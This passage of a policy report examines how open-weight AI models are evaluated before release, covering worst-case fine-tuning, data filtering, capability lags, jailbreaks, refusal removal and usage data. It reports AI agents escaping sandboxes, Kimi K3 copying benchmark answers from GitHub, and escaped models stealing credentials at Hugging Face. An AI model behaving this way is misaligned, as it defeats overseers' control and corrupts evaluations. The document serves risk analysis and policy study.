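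The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers also said they might have underestimated the model because their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simpler than some that other researchers had used successfully.

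### What METR recommended

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By OpenAI's count, they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked high-urgency.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency.

| METR's high-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
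| --- | --- |
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran every model |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change as the model gets more computing time or attempts | Published plots for some of the tests |
| State what skills, data and computing power the assumed attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
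| Separate refusals from real inability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counts the first five as adopted and the last as partly addressed. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of all 17 suggestions, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on safeguards.

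OpenAI declined some of the high-urgency advice, including a proposal to let the model generate several attempts in every test and pick the best one. It had tried this in some experiments and expected little benefit from doing it in the rest. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, replying that removing it would leave a major gap.

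The missing criteria matter more than the tally, because an outsider who saw the scores still couldn't tell whether the model had passed. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so the outcome seemed to depend heavily on that one test. It also isn't clear which expert baseline a model has to beat. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI tried scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of individual experts, but none reached the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers.

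When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI also describes the final judgment as "holistic", which lets it take the tests' flaws into account but also lets it choose a convenient answer. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds, or at least to show any changes to outside reviewers before testing begins.

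METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request but did not change its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

The review also left out one plausible route to harm. A biotechnology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone else could then misuse a model more capable than any OpenAI had tested, without paying for the retraining.

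### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. It tested both models itself, hired outside testers and made versions that comply with harmful requests.

Thinking Machines divided its internal tests into three groups. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and examined what the models knew and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including harmful tasks given to a model that operates other software. In the third, testers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

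Four organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general violations of Thinking Machines' rules. Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

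The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous abilities. These versions gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what other open models gave. Thinking Machines therefore judged that release was unlikely to add material risk.

This appears to be a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. Training a model to stop refusing exposes abilities it already has, but an attacker with good data could also add new ones.

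Outsiders also can't check the conclusion, because the company published no scores for the dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores only for refusals. On FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs adversarial requests with harmless ones, Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part and 95.9% on the harmless part, compared with 36.0% and 98.5% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 71.6% and 96.9% for the smaller model. These figures are useful to a company building a chatbot on Inkling but have little bearing on what an attacker could do by retraining it.

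The programmer Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The card does disclose that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and it recommends that businesses using the model add separate filters.

The four outside testers are a strength because they brought expertise in different kinds of harm and had access before release. But the public has only the developer's summary of their findings. A commission would need the testers' reports, as well as how much training the altered models received and how each scored.

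### Removing dangerous material before training

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. Keeping that knowledge out of the model from the start might be more durable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch with and without texts on potentially dangerous biology.

Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. To filter the data, a program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, another model reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept those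 it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons, as a proxy for hazardous information. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

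The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The filter could still make the models less useful to some people. A vaccine researcher might want exactly the virology that it removes, and standard benchmarks would barely show the loss.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

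One of those earlier methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. It worked well until the model was fine-tuned, but then quickly failed, even when the fine-tuning data was harmless encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models kept their protection after the same fine-tuning. A business that adapts a model protected only by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

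Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on the attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend. The comparison is rough, because small models are cheaper to retrain. Still, O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think a lack of good data is more likely to hold attackers back. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

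Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. However, a model can also explain a difficult paper and apply it to the reader's problem, which a search engine doesn't do.

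Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied abstracts. But combining fine-tuning with supplied information defeated every defence the researchers tried. Teaching the models false biology did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch most precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming.

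OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then found no visible difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two results are compatible, since halving the text on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, while removing nearly all of it may not. Gpt-oss is also far more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may be able to infer some of the missing information.

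In July 2026 Thinking Machines still considered it an open question whether a capable model could work out knowledge that had been filtered from its training data. Experiments on small models can't answer that question, and developers of large models have to decide on filtering before an expensive training run begins. The company described the filtering experiments as early promise but did not cite them as a reason to consider Inkling safe. In August, the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models.

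### How far a reviewer can rely on a negative result

If testers retrain a model and it gives dangerous help, they have shown that it can be made to do so. If it doesn't, the model may be incapable of giving such help, or the testers may have tried too little. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month Anthropic said that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

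A small calculation shows how weak a string of failures can be. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each simulated-network test and saw no unaided success. If the attempts are independent, 30 failures in a row are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate *p* as high as the one that solves

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.905¹², or roughly 70%. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to push the upper limit down to 1%. The true rate for gpt-oss was probably far below 9.5%, because it failed on every network and often for basic reasons. But the case for that rests on how it failed more than on the number of trials.

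The OpenAI researchers estimated that their model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many tries while searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but would probably set off an alarm before making that many against a live network.

The result also depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they start, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Without such a description, one developer could test against an amateur with a laptop and another against a well-funded laboratory, and both could report that their model was safe. OpenAI's description was fairly specific, so METR could see that it left out the start-up.

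Most of the biology tests measure whether a model can answer questions, but building a weapon takes more than that. A trial comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only ordinary resources would come closer to what OpenAI means by High capability. Such trials are slower and more expensive, and organisers have to use harmless tasks as stand-ins. Without their results, a high score on the question sets is a reason for concern but doesn't establish that novices would succeed.

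Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Such safeguards offer much less reassurance when a model's weights are open, so the same uncertain result could justify selling access to a model but withholding its weights.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. Worst-case testing may reduce this problem. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which small amounts of fine-tuning brought out abilities that a model had not shown. Such testing can still miss abilities, particularly if the testers don't know which ones to look for.

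A negative result becomes weaker evidence over time, even though the weights stay the same, because attackers can combine an old model with better search tools, new training methods or data that didn't exist when the developer tested it. OpenAI's researchers found that several ways of improving gpt-oss's performance barely helped, but they could only try techniques known in 2025. They also acknowledged that further large-scale training on the biology documents that had been filtered out might produce gains that their method missed.

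New versions make test results obsolete even faster. On 5 November 2026, about three months after Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scored it at 31 on a general index of ability, 18 points above its predecessor, and its score on a test of automating office work rose from 5% to 46%. The July tests could not have covered this model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) therefore announced a closed launch first, with the weights to be released once outside testers had finished.

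A commission could require a new test for each version and periodic retests of already public weights. Defenders could still learn from a worrying retest what attackers can now do, and developers would have a corrected baseline for measuring their next models.

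## What measurements of released models show

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking permission. Government institutes and security companies have measured how capable the leading open-weight models are. Other organisations have tried to record how people use them and what harm results.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of closed models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them.

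The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

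The seven-month figure comes from a test on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better.

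AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-run company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. An attacker who retrained one, as in worst-case testing, might close some of the gap.

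AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The gap appears to have narrowed, but each period included so few models that one unusually good release could account for much of the change.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately, on different benchmarks, after downloading the weights to its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, four months older. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, six months older. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test, as these percentage scores show:

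| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges, public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
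| ExploitBench: attacks on part of the Chrome browser, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores like a frontier model on the science questions, but only about half as high as Mythos Preview on PortBench. The science test is so easy for current models that it barely separates them. Public questions may also have been in the models' training data, which is why CAISI keeps PortBench private. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

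Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 about 21%, so differences of a few points may come from the test setup. Kimi K3 never reached the test's most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

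Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That success shows that a downloadable model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in. How often it would succeed is very uncertain, because one success in ten independent attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

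The two institutes called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the model's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including browser attacks, and particular skill at turning partial access into a complete attack.

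### What a lag in months means

In a later estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2, yet its lag is at the top of AISI's range, which is some evidence against a shrinking gap. But the tests differ, and closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, so the two figures don't show that the gap widened.

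*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. These figures show no steady trend since 2024.

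The lag also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though the model hadn't changed. Because Raschka counts from public availability, the figures leave out any time a laboratory had an equally good model in private.

A lag in months doesn't say how much less an open model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months. The ratio between closed and open models is then

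2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74,

so a closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If closed models doubled every two months instead, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. A stable lag gives defenders the same number of months to prepare, but they may have to prepare for a much bigger jump.

### Refusals in the models people download

CAISI also measured how readily GLM-5.2 helps with harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose.

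The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a harsher result from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though more often than American ones. The most likely explanation is that the testers asked different questions, and refusal rates depend heavily on how openly harmful a request sounds.

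CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions would therefore look dangerous. CAISI also tested a kind of safety that matters to businesses, which is whether instructions hidden in emails or documents can hijack a model. None of the public attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

CAISI acknowledges that all these refusal rates are a lower bound on possible misuse, because it tested only what people could achieve through prompts. The rates are still evidence of how much casual misuse is possible for people who run a model as its developer released it.

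Altered copies are also easy to find. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper) counts about 7,000 models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. In a pilot test, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on "abliterated" models, which are altered to suppress refusals. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that one such model answered when Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told it he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus.

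These findings establish that unguarded models are easy to obtain, but not how many people use them. The count of 7,000 may include many near-copies of the same few models, and an answer about poliovirus doesn't show that a novice could follow it successfully.

### How rarely developers adapt their tests to open weights

CAISI and AISI examined a few prominent models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reviews how developers across the field evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026.

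The researchers argue that most existing evaluation practices were made for closed models and don't account for risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices, PE1 to PE4, which they call "proportional evaluation". Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none.

A test designed for closed models falls short for open-weight ones partly because people may use a version the developer never tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a model can pass its evaluation and then be modified into many versions that would have failed, and nobody is required to check those versions before use. Public sites host millions of models, and a substantial share are modifications of a fairly small number of base releases. Each round of changes takes them further from what the developer tested.

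Even compressing a model could change its behaviour. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.AI appeared to serve that form to its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that compression hadn't noticeably weakened the model. This check is sensible for one copy, but an evaluator could hardly repeat it for thousands of copies.

The RAND review shows that developers rarely adapted their evaluations to open weights in the ways it recommends. They weren't ignoring an established standard, because Paskov and colleagues published these practices after all the models in the review had come out. The headline result also counts model families equally, regardless of how many people use them, and an untested model may be too weak to be dangerous. The review ended before the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Inkling, so it can't show whether practice improved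 over the summer.

### Misuse and the Kimi K3 escape

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is probably still sexual images of real people made without their consent, the harm Kapoor and colleagues identified in 2024. Victims can see the images, and investigators can often find the software people share to make them. Hacking is harder to trace to a particular model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent that got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it didn't know whether the agent ran on a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI later identified its own escaped models as the attackers,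 but if a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private machine, no company would have had records showing which model was used.

Kimi K3 also got out of a test environment that summer, though the results were much milder and it didn't break into anyone's systems. The security firm Frontier Security was testing it on a hacking benchmark and expected the environment to block internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the model explored the environment, found it could reach GitHub, and copied the benchmark's official files to look for solutions. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) adds that it then read the answer without solving the task.

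Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged that the environment had a leak, but took Kimi K3's use of it as a sign of weaker internal guardrails. One incident can't support that comparison, especially since closed models behaved worse that summer. MacCarthy notes that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems.

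The escape shows that Kimi K3 will sometimes take a forbidden shortcut when one is available, which has nothing to do with whether its weights are public. It also shows how cheating can distort benchmark results. If nobody had noticed that the model read the answers, its score would have overstated its hacking ability and made the gap with closed models look smaller.

### Benefits and adoption

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is one of the better-documented cases of an open-weight model helping a defender. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused much of this work. The staff ran the open model GLM-5.2 instead. They say that using it cut the analysis from days to hours and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

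The comparison is only with slower analysis, because nobody gave the same logs to a closed model with the restrictions removed. Hugging Face also hosts open models as a business and has the staff and computers to run a large one, which a small company under attack might lack. GLM-5.2 will work with attack code, which CAISI recorded as a weakness in its safeguards but which probably made the model more useful to Hugging Face.

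Measures of adoption are broader but less exact. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. These figures leave out developers who used neither, so they appear to describe only those who already use AI models, and the share of all developers would be lower. Open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it also published the figures that were unfavorable to open models.

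On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The ranking leaves out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model privately.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison favours Fireworks because it uses a figure reported in August for Fireworks and one from March for OpenAI, and excludes ChatGPT use. Cloutier and colleagues also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, whereas hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

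A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier.

None of these figures measures economic value directly, but prices give a rough idea of what users save. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, a saving of 60%. For Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, but even if the whole cost rose 4.6-fold, V4-Pro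 would cost about $1.29 per task. These savings apply to work that the cheaper model can do reliably, and disappear when it fails and someone has to start again.

Low prices help attackers too. At advertised prices, a full-length run against AISI's simulated network costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get far, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

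Some benefits of open-weight models barely appear in market data such as counts of paid tokens. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone.

### Why incident counts mislead

There are several problems with judging the relative safety of open and closed models by their number of incidents. The most serious publicly known escapes of summer 2026 involved closed models, but that does not show that open models are safer.

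The first is that nobody monitors most use of open-weight models, so abuse that a closed provider would find in its logs can go unrecorded. A fraud victim usually has no way of knowing which model wrote the message. An invented example shows how far this can distort a comparison:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 50 |
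| Share that anyone records | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 90 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 9 | 5 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 10 | 50 |

In this example, the records make open-weight models look safer both in total and per user, even though each of their users is five times as likely to cause harm. With different assumptions, the records could make these models look less safe than they are. In practice, the number of users is also unknown, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with thousands of customers, and many downloads are never used.

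Some misuse of open models may also be recorded as misuse of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. If an attacker develops a jailbreak that way and uses it on a closed service, the incident will probably be attributed to the closed service.

The incident records are uneven. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor whose entries carry AI-generated summaries of news reports. Its entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) correctly notes that the escape caused no direct harm. Three days later, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covered the same escape alongside others by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, so someone counting entries would count it twice. The second summary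 also attributes unauthorised cyber activities, including the Hugging Face breach, to the whole group, so a reader could easily conclude that Kimi K3 had attacked someone.

Counts can still show that a kind of harm happens, and a single well-investigated case is enough to do so. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on a provider's logs, such as models police recover from seized computers or surveys of the specialists companies call in after an attack.

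## How developers have decided on their own releases

Developers have to decide whether to release a model's weights before incident records and outside measurements are available, so they rely mostly on evidence they have collected themselves. The amount of testing they relied on varied widely across seven releases since 2019.

| Release | Tests before release | Standard | Who could stop it | What the public received |
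| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Studies of misuse, bias and detection by OpenAI and research partners | No strong evidence that people were misusing the versions already out | OpenAI | Weights in four steps, with reports |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Meta's tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness | Case-by-case approval of researchers | Meta, until the leak | A paper; weights for approved applicants only |
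| Llama 2, July 2023 | More than 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers | Enough adversarial testing, with no published pass mark | Meta | Weights in three sizes and a paper with safety scores |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Worst-case fine-tuning, with advice from outside reviewers | Below "High" capability, and little added to existing open models | OpenAI's leadership | Weights and test scores, but not the full criteria |
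| Inkling, July 2026 | Company tests, four outside testers, versions trained to comply | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models | Thinking Machines | Weights, a short model card and a summary of the findings |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Best-known safety tests came from outsiders after launch | No publicly known threshold | Moonshot, and possibly Beijing | Weights |
| Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Meta's own tests for the most severe risks | Thresholds in Meta's framework | Meta | Weights and a model card, with a full report to follow |

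### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters on 14 February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

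OpenAI and its research partners used those nine months to study GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. It released the full version anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

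That was a weak standard, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the versions they downloaded. The delay also lost much of its value in August, when two researchers from Brown University published their own replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Still, waiting nine months for the largest version did the public little harm, and OpenAI got some research out of it, though many people thought the caution absurd even then and GPT-2 looks harmless now.

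OpenAI's steps differed from most later staged releases. At each step, it published the weights of a larger model, so it could withhold the next model but could not withdraw those already released. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes the episode as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. The company's next open-weight language models were the two gpt-oss models, almost six years later.

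### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta first tried to choose who received its weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use only. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, so people could get the model without Meta's permission. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk.

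Meta dropped the application process when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Almost anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Meta published three sizes and held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test that model thoroughly against adversarial prompts, a reason developers rarely give in public.

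The LLaMA leak, a security failure, made releasing Llama 2 easier to justify, because anyone comparing Llama 2 with what was already available had to count the leaked model.

### OpenAI and Thinking Machines test before publishing

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, then released it in August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. State of AI, an industry review, puts its reasoning ability near that of OpenAI's o4-mini. After worst-case testing, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach "High" capability. Outside reviewers could criticise the tests but could not block the release.

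Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI based its decision on a standard that shifts, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The first objection is only partly right. OpenAI asked whether its model reached "High" capability and how it compared with other open models. The comparison shifts as new open models are released, but "High" is meant to be a fixed level, even if the company can revise it. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI's example evidently put little pressure on them.

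In July 2026, Thinking Machines mainly considered whether publishing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Inkling was no more capable of dangerous tasks than other models, but Thinking Machines did not treat that as sufficient. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This was sensible, because a model with no more knowledge of virology than others might still help a novice more if it can analyse a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

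However, the company doesn't explain how it measured ease of use, and its conclusion rests largely on the fact that people could already download models at least as strong. It names its four outside testers but not the people who approved the release or could have refused it. Inkling also resembles existing models partly by design. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

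### Thinking Machines' plan for staged release

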